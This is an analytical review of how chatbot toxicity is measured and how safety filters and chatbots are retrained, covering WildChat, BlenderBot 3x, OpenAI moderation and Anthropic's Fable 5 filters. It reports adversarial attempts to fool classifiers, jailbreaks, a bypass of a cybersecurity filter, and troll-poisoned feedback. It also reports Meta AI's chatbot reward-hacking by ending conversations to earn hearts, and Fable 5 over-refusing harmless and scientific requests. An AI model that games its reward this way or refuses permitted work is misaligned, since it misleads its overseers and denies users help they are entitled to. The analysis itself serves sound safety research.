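In the BlenderBot 3 row, most of the toxicity seems to have come from users. The later logs are less clear, since Detoxify marked users' messages more often and OpenAI's tool marked the chatbots' messages slightly more often in two of the three collections. The LMSYS row is weak evidence because Zhao and colleagues checked only 1,000 examples from that collection, and a difference of one percentage point amounts to a few dozen messages at most.

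Yan and colleagues found that on all five platforms, conversations in which the user's messages scored high for toxicity also tended to have high-scoring replies. The rank correlations were between 0.45 and 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in order. The researchers concluded that toxic users elicit toxic replies. That is likely, but the correlation alone can't establish it, because averages over a whole conversation don't show whether the user or the chatbot was toxic first. A shared subject would also produce this pattern. For example, if a user pastes in a hateful post and asks for a summary, a classifier may mark both the post and the summary as toxic.

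OpenAI's tool classed 88.5% of the toxic user messages in WildChat as sexual, so much of what was marked toxic was not abuse in the ordinary sense. The most common type of request was for creative writing or help with writing. A user who asks for an erotic story and gets one has no reason to complain, though the operator may well object. The WildChat rates therefore measure a different fault from BlenderBot 3's 1.1% and can't be compared directly with it.

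Some users pasted in jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules. Zhao and colleagues counted the seven most common ones, and their figures imply about 5,000 successful attempts. That is roughly 3% of the chatbot messages that either grader marked as toxic. Counting later replies in the same chats would raise the share, but copied jailbreaks appear to explain only a small part of the toxicity in WildChat.

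### How far the graders disagree

In WildChat, at least one of two tools, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic, but both flagged only 3.7%. For the chatbot's messages, the figures were 6.6% and 2.5%. Counting only messages that both tools flagged would cut the reported rate by more than half.

Zhao and colleagues read some of the messages that only one grader had marked as toxic and found that most really were, so each grader had missed many toxic messages. Some of the disagreement also comes from the settings. Zhao and colleagues counted a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a low threshold, and left OpenAI's tool at its own thresholds.

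The choice of grader can also change which company's chatbot ranks worst. In ShareChat, Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's messages, the highest rate of the five chatbots, and 3.7% of Grok's. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.3% of Grok's messages, the highest rate, and 3.1% of Claude's, which put Claude below Gemini. Using either grader alone would have hidden this disagreement. Claude's rates are the least certain because the collection has only 946 Claude conversations.

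### Did the rate move when the model changed?

WildChat covers a period in which OpenAI updated its models. In April and May 2023, the graders marked the chatbot's messages as toxic more often than the users'. After June, the rate of toxic replies fell sharply and kept declining, and the graders marked users' messages more often than the chatbot's. Zhao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to OpenAI's 27 June update.

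The timing fits, and an update aimed at this kind of output could have caused the drop. But Zhao and colleagues also suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October because it cost too much. One of the two models therefore disappeared from the data within days of the update, and some of its users presumably left too. If GPT-4's users had been asking for more erotic fiction, or GPT-4 had been more willing to write it, the rate would have dropped in July without any update. Sending the same recorded messages to the old and new models would have distinguished these explanations.

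OpenAI's tool flagged 5.2% of chatbot messages in WildChat and 3.2% in ShareChat, which extends to October 2025. The lower rate in ShareChat is not good evidence of progress either. WildChat's users were anonymous and had free access, while ShareChat's users had all chosen to create a public link to their conversation, and people are presumably less likely to share chats that would embarrass them.

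### What OpenAI has counted

Companies can examine unpublished conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives October 2025 estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of distress.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
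| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, according to Yan and colleagues, so 0.15% of them is about a million people a week.

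These figures describe the users and don't measure the quality of the replies, which may well be good even when a user is in distress. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about mental health and in those about suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates before or after the update, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. With a million people involved each week, many more would receive poor replies in the first case than in the second.

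OpenAI published absolute scores on a set of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, where the updated model's replies met the company's guidelines 92% of the time. OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models had handled them poorly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

Such rare events are hard to count even with access to every conversation. Suppose that 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, which matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.01%. A classifier with 99% recall finds 99 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 messages without such signs, so its flag rate is about eleven times the true prevalence. BlenderBot 3's users underreported by about the same factor. OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty of measuring rare events, compared it to screening for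 a rare disease, and said that small differences in method could change its estimates considerably.

Human reviewers don't always agree on which replies are acceptable. The psychiatrists and psychologists OpenAI asked to judge particular replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also cautioned that its later measurements might not be comparable with these, because its definitions and tools would keep changing.

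On 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report on violence prevention and related subjects in early 2027. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first edition will cover July to December 2026 and that new ones will follow every six months. OpenAI says it will explain how it trains its systems to detect and respond to such problems, give anonymised examples, and describe new safeguards and policy changes. It also promises "relevant data" but has not said which data. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of banned accounts, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically or the error rate of its system for guessing users' ages.

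The first edition will also cover a period in which the rules changed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will stop reconstructing past attacks for users of any age, whatever their reason for asking, with the new limits due to start within weeks of the announcement. A reply that was acceptable in August may therefore count as a failure in December. A single rate for the half-year will be hard to interpret unless OpenAI reports the months separately or applies the same rules to all of them.

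The only figure OpenAI has released so far for this period has the same weakness. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but Rijo notes that it gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many users or conversations the cases came from. If the next count is 400, violent plans may have become more common, or OpenAI's reviewers may have become more willing to refer cases to the police.

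## Experiments on retraining the safety classifier

Several years before BlenderBot 3 let them learn from real users, researchers at Facebook, now Meta, were retraining safety classifiers on unsafe messages from paid workers that the classifiers had failed to catch.

### Training on messages that fooled the classifier

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) began with a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. Paid workers tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would label safe. After collecting 1,000 of these, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and the older data, and workers attacked the new version. There were three rounds, and from the second on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

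Workers could earn up to five points at a time, with two tries for each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. By the third round, they also had to use less profanity and more negation. Profanity appeared in only 1.2% of the offensive messages from that round, compared with about 18% of those from a comparison group with no classifier to beat.

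With a score of 1.6 out of five, workers still earned about a third of the points. They scored higher when they could reply within a conversation, averaging 2.89 against the classifier from the third round. A message that is harmless on its own can be unsafe in context, such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" in reply to someone who has asked whether to hurt themselves.

Retraining made the classifier more likely to flag text in general, whether offensive or harmless. On Wikipedia comments, its recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1% over the three rounds, but its precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 1,000 offensive comments in the test, the final classifier caught about 45 more than the original and wrongly flagged about 205 more harmless ones.

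Dinan and colleagues report an F1 of 0 for the original classifier on the messages from every round, and for the first retrained version on those from the second round. They explain that this is by design, since a message entered the collection only if those classifiers had missed it. A test set built this way can be used to measure whether a later classifier catches those messages, but not how good the earlier classifiers were overall. The data from BlenderBot 3's users later had a less obvious version of the same problem.

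In 2020, Xu and colleagues had workers attack chatbots instead of a classifier, in 14-message conversations. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) found that workers provoked more unsafe replies when told to ask open questions about sensitive subjects than when they relied on obvious profanity. Workers also improved with practice, both within a conversation and from one to the next.

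The project produced 5,784 conversations. A classifier trained partly on them scored an F1 of 80.8 on held-out conversations of the same kind, compared with 61.5 for the best classifier trained without them. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that the new classifier had an advantage because no other was trained on examples so similar to the test set. Its F1 was still 78.3 when they gave it single messages without the preceding conversation, so most of the gain came from the new examples.

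Xu and colleagues then used the classifier as a filter. On 180 adversarial conversations, human judges rated 55% of the unfiltered bot's replies safe and 94.4% of the filtered bot's. This is strong evidence that the filter worked against this kind of attack. But a canned response normally counts as safe, so a filter that blocked every reply would have scored close to 100%. To check for this, they asked people which bot they would rather talk to for a long time, and found no significant difference between the two.

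### The BlenderBot 3x classifier

The classifier in BlenderBot 3's filter was trained on all of these collections. For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues trained a new version on the same data plus annotated messages from the public release. The table gives each classifier's F1 on unsafe messages, in percent.

| Test set | Old classifier | New classifier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 deployment data | 51.42 | 98.44 | +47.02 |
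| Workers' conversations with chatbots | 80.48 | 80.49 | +0.01 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.96 | 84.36 | +0.40 |
| Offensive messages written with no classifier to beat | 93.64 | 93.84 | +0.20 |
| Offensive messages written to fool a classifier | 86.21 | 78.71 | −7.50 |

Xu and colleagues' conclusion that performance on the standard public datasets "remains unaffected" is true of three of the four. On the fourth, which contains messages written to fool a classifier, F1 fell by 7.5 points. For every 100 unsafe messages caught in that dataset, the old classifier made about 32 mistakes (misses and false alarms combined) and the new one made about 54.

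F1 alone doesn't show whether the new classifier missed more of these messages or wrongly flagged more harmless ones. The new examples may have made the classifier better suited to the way BlenderBot and its users talked, but less suited to the carefully disguised insults in this test. The result could also be partly due to chance in a single training run. Either way, it should have worried a company expecting determined attackers.

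The gain on deployment data is large enough to need explaining too. An F1 of 98.44 means about three mistakes for every 100 unsafe messages caught. The new classifier was trained on examples from all five collections but scored no higher than 94 on the other four, so the deployment test was probably easier. When Xu and colleagues tested their reward model, they used only messages on which all three annotators agreed. If they did the same here, they removed the ambiguous messages that are hardest to classify.

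The new classifier is also unlikely to score 98.44 on the bot's ordinary replies. At the rate annotators found, 10,000 replies would include 110 unsafe ones, and the classifier could make only three or four mistakes across all 10,000 to reach that score. A false positive rate of just 0.1% would produce about ten mistakes.

### Why 51.42 is an unfair baseline

Meta collected the deployment data while the old classifier was running as the live filter, so the unsafe replies in the data are ones it had missed. Xu and colleagues say this in a note under their results, but their summary presents the rise from 51.42 simply as a large improvement.

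The hypothetical chatbot from the first section drafts 10,000 replies, of which 100 are unsafe. Its filter blocks 80 of the unsafe drafts and 198 harmless ones, so the conversation log contains only the other 9,722 drafts, including the 20 unsafe ones that the filter missed. If engineers test the old classifier on that log, they will measure a recall of zero, even though it caught 80% of the unsafe drafts.

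Suppose that they also test two retrained classifiers, A and B. The table shows how many unsafe drafts each one catches.

| Classifier | Of the 80 that the old filter blocked | Of the 20 that users saw | Of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| A | 76 | 15 | 91 |
| B | 55 | 15 | 70 |

A is better than the old classifier and B is worse, although both have a recall of 75% on the log, compared with zero for the old classifier. B has learned to catch the old classifier's misses, but it now gets wrong much of what the old classifier got right.

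The old BlenderBot 3 classifier scored 51.42 rather than zero, probably because the test included users' messages, which stayed in the log whether or not the classifier flagged them. Xu and colleagues don't break down the test set, but their annotation counts allow a rough check. Annotators judged about 740 of the users' messages inappropriate. They also agreed with about 1,230 of the "inappropriate" flags on the bot's replies and would have found about 70 more unsafe replies among those without feedback.

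Imagine that the test had the same mix, and that the old classifier caught every unsafe message from users, missed every unsafe reply and never raised a false alarm:

recall = 740 ÷ (740 + 1,230 + 70) ≈ 36%

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.36 ÷ (1 + 0.36) ≈ 53%

The close match with 51.42 may be a coincidence, because the real classifier was certainly not that good on users' messages and annotators upheld some flags for reasons other than safety. But the calculation shows that selection alone could give an excellent classifier a score this low.

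The new classifier may still be much better than the old one. Meta had found unsafe replies that its filter let through, and training on them is a sensible way to catch similar ones. But the 47-point difference doesn't measure how many more unsafe drafts the new filter would block in a live conversation.

To measure that, engineers have to save the blocked drafts and ask people to review random samples of both blocked and unblocked drafts. In the example, they might review half of the 278 blocked drafts and a tenth of the 9,722 others. Reviewers would find about 40 unsafe drafts in the first sample and two in the second. Multiplying the first count by two and the second by ten gives 80 unsafe drafts blocked and 20 missed, which matches the old classifier's true recall of 80%. Engineers could weight the same reviewed drafts in the same way to find that A is better than the old classifier and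 B is worse. The blocked sample would also contain about 99 harmless drafts, which is evidence of over-blocking that can't be seen in the log.

The recall estimate is uncertain mainly because reviewers found only two unsafe drafts in the sample of 972 unblocked ones. The filter could plausibly have missed from two or three to about 70 unsafe drafts in total, so its recall could be as low as 53% or as high as 97%. Reviewing more unblocked drafts would narrow this range, but reviewers would spend most of their time on harmless ones.

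### Choosing which live messages to label

OpenAI faced the same shortage of unsafe examples when it built its moderation system. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported that only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Finding one hateful threat would mean reading nearly 6,000 random prompts on average.

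The system first drew a large random sample from the company's live traffic and scored it with the current classifier. From this sample, people then labelled some texts chosen at random, some that the classifier scored as likely violations, and some with scores near 0.5, where it was least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen by this combined method were undesirable, compared with 3.4% of those chosen purely at random. The random texts kept part of the data representative of real traffic, and they were the only ones likely to include violations that the classifier had scored as safe with high confidence.

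Markov and colleagues measured the benefit on about 5,500 messages from live traffic. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's precision across all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Category | Public data only | With 69,000 synthetic examples added | With 60,000 live examples also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
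| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

This comparison is better evidence for training on deployment data than the BlenderBot 3x result, because it uses newly trained classifiers, none of which had been the live filter. Examples from deployment helped more than synthetic ones in every category, and the self-harm classifier was close to useless without the deployment examples.

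The synthetic examples mainly addressed a different fault. An earlier version of the classifier had labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, apparently because the words appeared so often in hateful training examples. The researchers used templates to generate sentences that applied the same negative descriptions to groups of people and to random objects such as a blanket. Training on these sentences reduced the classifier's tendency to treat naming a group as hateful in itself, but didn't remove it. A company that adds the violations it catches to the training data could make this fault worse, unless it also adds harmless messages about the same groups.

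### Classifiers that read the rules

A trained classifier learns a company's rules from labelled examples, so when the rules change, people have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain it. Some newer classifiers are language models that take the written rules as input each time they classify a text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two such models, which anyone can download and use with their own rules. Users can sometimes change what these models flag just by editing a paragraph of the rules.

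On the test set that OpenAI released with its 2022 moderation system, both models had an F1 of 82.9%, compared with 80.4% and 78.7% for the general-purpose models OpenAI made them from. Both safety models did much worse on an internal test that gave them several policies at once and required the right answer for all of them. The larger model got 46.3% of texts right and the smaller one 43.6%, while Safety Reasoner, a more capable model that OpenAI uses internally, got 52.2%.

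Those figures understate the models' accuracy on each policy. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies would get all seven right only 48% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Still, a company that wants to know which rule a reply breaks can't yet rely on these models alone.

OpenAI also found that conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better than a model that reads the rules, so retraining is still useful. Running a reasoning model over every message also takes a lot of time and computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs while the conversation continues, which avoids a delay but means a user may see an unsafe reply before the system intervenes.

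The first classifier, which uses less compute, limits how many unsafe replies the system can catch. If it sends 90% of unsafe replies to the second classifier, and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Improving the second classifier cannot raise that above 90%. The first classifier also brings back the selection problem, because a company that retrains only on cases the second classifier has examined will never learn what the first one missed.

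### The price of catching more

Most corrections that raise a filter's recall also make it block more harmless replies. The number of additional harmless replies blocked for each additional unsafe one caught depends heavily on how common unsafe replies are. The table shows this ratio for a hypothetical lower threshold that raises recall from 80% to 90% and the false positive rate from 2% to 4%.

| Prevalence of unsafe replies | Extra harmless replies blocked per extra unsafe reply caught |
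|---|---|
| 36%, as in the test set of workers' conversations with chatbots | 0.4 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 0.1% | 200 |

A change that looks like a bargain on an adversarial test set can therefore be very expensive in ordinary use.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) compared several settings of a filter for AI agents on 2,000 messages. The basic version wrongly blocked 37 messages and wrongly approved 249. Adding a list of permitted requests and then revising the instructions reduced wrong approvals to 47 and left wrong blocks almost unchanged at 36. Using lists of both permitted and forbidden requests reduced wrong approvals further, to 20, but raised wrong blocks to 82.

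One of the other settings wrongly approved 488 of the 2,000 messages, so at least that many should have been blocked. This minimum can be used to estimate the strictest setting's effect in ordinary use. If only 1% of messages deserved blocking and the error rates stayed the same, moving from 47 wrong approvals to 20 would correspond to catching at most five or six more bad messages in 10,000 and blocking at least 300 more harmless ones.

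Published rates of over-blocking vary widely. *PGuard* (2026) tested several versions of a new filter on harmless real traffic, where they blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of text queries on average but at most 0.6% of queries in traffic that included images. On two sets of test questions designed to measure over-blocking, they blocked between 6% and 15% of questions on average. None of these numbers alone is the filter's false positive rate, because each depends on what people were asking.

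Anthropic has reported much lower rates for filters designed to stop jailbreaks that unlock a wide range of dangerous answers. Cunningham et al. (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic, or one query in 2,000. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* puts the previous version's false positive rate at 0.38%, or about one legitimate query in 260. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the newer system runs a first check that needs little compute on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. It appears to have both reduced over-blocking and become harder to defeat, whereas moving a threshold improves one only by worsening the other.

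Anthropic nevertheless chose a much stricter setting for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and said in its launch post that it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than ideal. Customers soon complained that the model refused harmless prompts. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that the filters triggered in "less than five percent of sessions". This figure isn't comparable with a rate per request, because a session can contain many requests. If sessions averaged ten requests and the filter triggered once in 5% of sessions, it would be blocking 0.5% of requests.

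The effect was far greater on scientific subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions dropped from 93.18% to 55.56% in tests affected by its safeguards. Nearly all of that loss is over-blocking, because these are exam questions, though few ordinary users ask so many questions like these.

After Amazon researchers found a way around Anthropic's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Like the 98.44 for BlenderBot 3x, the 99% measures performance on the kind of case that prompted the retraining.

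At launch, the biology classifier blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic rewrote its rules to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology blocks by about 85% in testing. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so users usually still got some answer.

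Anthropic defends the original filter's breadth by arguing that helping someone make a biological weapon could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. That argument is reasonable for weapons, where blocking hundreds of harmless questions to stop one dangerous answer may be worthwhile, but it would be much harder to defend for rude replies. The company says it verified that the retrained filter still generally triggers on harmful requests, but it doesn't report recall for either version, so the 85% figure measures only how much less the filter blocks.

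## Experiments on retraining the chatbot itself

Retraining the filter does not change the chatbot's drafts. To make the drafts safer, engineers have to train the chatbot itself on examples of good and bad replies, but users never vote on most replies.

### From votes to a reward model

For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to label the replies that nobody had rated. They had 94,428 votes from users and 22,928 messages that paid annotators had judged good or bad. The table compares reward models trained on different mixtures of this data. The first column of results shows how often each model's labels matched the annotators' judgments, and the second shows its accuracy on a separate test of safe and offensive messages.

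| Training data | Good or bad | Safe or offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' votes, without unreliable users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Annotators' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Annotators' labels and the cleaned votes | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Annotators' labels, votes and older safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Each paid label improved the reward model far more than each vote did. With only 1,931 annotated messages and no votes, the model reached 82.5% accuracy on validation data, slightly higher than with about 79,000 votes. Once it had all the annotators' labels, adding the votes raised its accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point in that comparison.

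The 79% makes the vote-trained models look better on safety than they were. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 10% of the messages in that collection are unsafe. If the test had the same mix, a rule that called every message safe would have scored 90%. Only the version trained on the older safety datasets clearly beats that, and Xu and colleagues used it in most of their later experiments.

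### Removing unreliable users

Xu and colleagues cleaned the votes with a method that Ju and colleagues had tested on simulated trolls. Ju and colleagues gave each simulated user about ten messages whose correct labels were known. Half the users were honest, and the other half gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier trained on this mixture had an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when every user was honest.

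The most successful method splits the data into several parts. It trains a classifier on all but one part, predicts the labels in the part left out, and repeats this until every label has a prediction to compare it with. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, the method deletes everything from that user. For the remaining users, it deletes only the individual labels that disagree. This reduced the error rate from 31% to 12%, compared with the 8% that perfect removal of the wrong labels would have given. Judging each label without considering who gave it reduced the error rate only to 19%.

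The method failed against trolls who submitted only disguised offensive messages and labelled them all safe. Cleaning the data raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the classifier had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from. This gap is worrying because someone who coaxes a chatbot into subtle abuse and gives it a thumbs-up is behaving much like these trolls.

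When there were no trolls, cleaning raised the error rate from 4% to 5% because it deleted some honest labels. This method can also flag users with unusual but sincere opinions as trolls, and a company that removes them trains its chatbot on the majority's preferences. For BlenderBot 3x, the gain from cleaning was small (80.7% to 82.0%), perhaps because most users had voted honestly.

### The Cringe loss

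A language model normally learns by raising the probability of each word in its training examples. This works for good replies but gives engineers no way to use bad ones. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao et al., 2022) proposed a method that uses both. A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce, and this one is large when the model prefers a word from a bad reply to a plausible alternative.

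The method goes through a bad reply one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word):

1. The model receives the conversation and the bad reply up to that point, and gives a score to every word that could come next.
2. The program sets aside the word that the bad reply actually used and takes the model's highest-scoring alternatives, of which there were five in the safety experiments.
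3. It draws one of these at random, favouring those with higher scores.
4. It calculates the loss from the two scores, and training adjusts the model to lower the score of the bad word and raise that of the alternative.

The formula for the loss is:

loss = ln(1 + e^(score of bad word − score of alternative))

Suppose the bad reply is "You are stupid". After "You are", the model gives "stupid" a score of 3.0, and the program draws "right", which has a score of 2.5. The loss is ln(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.97. If training lowers the score of "stupid" to 1.0 and raises the score of "right" to 3.0, the loss falls to about 0.13. Engineers add this loss to the ordinary loss for good replies, multiplied by a weight that determines how much the bad examples count.

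The method is crude because it penalises every word in a bad reply, including the harmless "You" and "are". It also relies on the model to supply a decent alternative, and a model that often produces insults may produce another. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the model is already good enough to suggest reasonable words.

After the first round of training, the model writes new replies, a classifier labels them good or bad, and training starts again with the labeled replies added to the data. The second round can therefore correct mistakes the model still makes.

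Adolphs and colleagues tested retraining on a small early version of BlenderBot, giving it offensive Wikipedia comments to answer. Their safety classifier rated 59.4% of the original model's replies safe, 94.5% after one round of retraining and 99.9% after two. The last figure is weak evidence by itself, because the same classifier had labelled the replies between rounds. They also tested the model with Perspective API, which had no part in the training, and the share of replies rated safe rose from 77.2% to 99.9%. The improvement was therefore real, though it was about 23 percentage points by this measure, compared with 40 by the classifier.

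### Better replies that were no safer

Xu and colleagues first tested their methods on the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. Training on everything users had written made the bot worse, which is unsurprising given how many of those messages were abusive. Training on the reward model's labels with the Cringe loss worked much better, raising the share of replies that the reward model rated good from 83.3% to 90.4%, and to 94.5% after a second round. Training on good replies alone reached 90.3%, so most of the first-round gain came from imitating them.

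They then tested, without a filter, whether the replies were also safer. They sorted conversations from the public release into four levels by the share of messages the old safety classifier had flagged, from none to at least 5%. At the most adversarial level, the new safety classifier rated 64.2% of the original model's replies safe, but only 59.8% of its replies after one round of training on general approval.

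That fall may be due to chance. All the published safety percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 replies per level, so the difference would be 22 replies. But the results show no sign of an improvement. The most likely reason is that the reward model scored replies on many faults at once. Only a small share of the deployed bot's bad replies had been inappropriate, so a model could score much higher by staying on topic without becoming any less offensive. Xu and colleagues also suspected that some replies labelled good were in fact unsafe.

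### Teaching the model a safe reply

The next experiments added training examples aimed at safety. One version treated the bot's unsafe replies as bad examples for the Cringe loss. Another replaced each unsafe reply in the training data with the same canned response, so that the model would learn to produce it without a filter. Because a model can overuse a sentence it has seen thousands of times, a third version used responses that varied in wording and mentioned something from the user's last message. A fourth kept these varied responses and also included them as bad examples in safe conversations, where changing the subject would be a mistake.

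The table shows the results for the calmest and the most adversarial conversations. "Word overlap" measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the bot's replies match ones written by Meta's researchers.

| Training | Safe, calmest | Safe, most adversarial | Rated good by reward model | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.2% | 64.2% | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| General approval | 97.8% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 17.5 |
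| Approval, unsafe replies as bad examples | 98.0% | 64.8% | 71.3% | 12.3 |
| Approval, one canned response | 100% | 99.4% | 39.7% | 13.8 |
| Approval, varied responses | 100% | 99.4% | 87.7% | 15.6 |
| Approval, varied responses and when not to use them | 100% | 99.6% | 90.4% | 17.2 |

Teaching the model only what to avoid barely improved safety, and the model often produced incoherent replies. Xu and colleagues thought it lacked examples of what to say about sensitive subjects. Teaching it to give a single canned response made it almost perfectly safe by the classifier's measure, but it also changed the subject when nothing was wrong, so it over-blocked even without a filter. Showing it when not to use the canned response fixed this without lowering the safety score.

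The same safety classifier chose the unsafe replies for training and scored the results, so any kind of unsafe reply that it didn't recognise was missing from both the training data and the scores. The count of unsafe replies could therefore fall to zero even if the chatbot still gave such replies. The reward model's scores are circular in the same way, because it had labelled the approved replies.

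Some of the evidence does not have this problem. Word overlap compares the bot's replies with replies that people wrote, and it was slightly higher for the last version (17.2) than for the original model (16.5), so the bot probably had not become useless in ordinary conversation. But Xu and colleagues report no second grader for safety like the one Adolphs and colleagues used. The rise from 64.2% to 99.6% probably reflects a large improvement, but the true share of safe replies could be noticeably lower than 99.6%.

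### What annotators thought of the large model

For the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues used human graders, which avoids the circularity. They had each model reply to 213 random conversations, all with safe contexts, that the reward model had not been trained on. Annotators judged these replies as they had judged the deployed bot's.

| Model | Good | Inappropriate | Off topic | Nonsensical |
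|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| After one round of Cringe training | 88.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| After two rounds | 90.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| After three rounds (BlenderBot 3x) | 94.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The rise in good replies is probably too large to be due to chance, even if annotators saw only one reply per conversation. The fall in inappropriate replies is much less certain. Some percentages in the results are as low as 0.2%, which would require more than 400 replies. If there were 500 replies for each model, the fall from 1.3% to 0.4% would be a difference of four or five replies.

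The first round made no difference to inappropriate replies, much as general approval had not made the smaller model safer. Later rounds did better, but perhaps not only because the process was repeated. After studying the first round's errors, Xu and colleagues also added rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, and used a label only when the labelling models were more than 80% confident in it.

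The test also gives little evidence about adversarial conversations, where the original bot had behaved worst, because all the contexts were safe. Xu and colleagues don't mention canned-response training in their account of the large model. The smaller model's near-perfect scores therefore may not apply to BlenderBot 3x.

### Optimising for hearts

Meta later tried training directly on users' approval at a far larger scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, though only about 0.1% of replies receive one. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot on live users.

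| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The chatbot became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes said goodbye for no reason. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The model therefore learned to end conversations. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

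Training on hearts also conflicted with safety. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only slightly. Han and colleagues say the experiment maintained helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in their offline tests. OpenAI described a similar conflict after the GPT-4o rollback.

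A user's next message might be more informative than a heart or a vote. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from it. The program calculates the probability of each word in the original reply, first without the user's complaint and then with it. Words that become less probable with the complaint included were presumably part of the mistake, and training makes them less likely. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements from another method that learns from users' written feedback. However, its experiments used a fixed set of conversations, so the model could not influence the people whose feedback it would learn from next.

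However, written feedback can be sparse and misleading. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, *WildReward* (2026) found that about 82% of users' follow-up messages expressed no opinion of the reply and 17% were negative. Some users complained about correct refusals, just as Meta AI's users withheld hearts from them. Feedback also doesn't always lead to a better answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compared answers a strong model wrote after seeing the user's complaint with answers it wrote from scratch. A reward model preferred the answers informed by the complaint only 44% of the time when its scoring took the complaint into account, and 9% when it didn't.

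### Harm that users approve of

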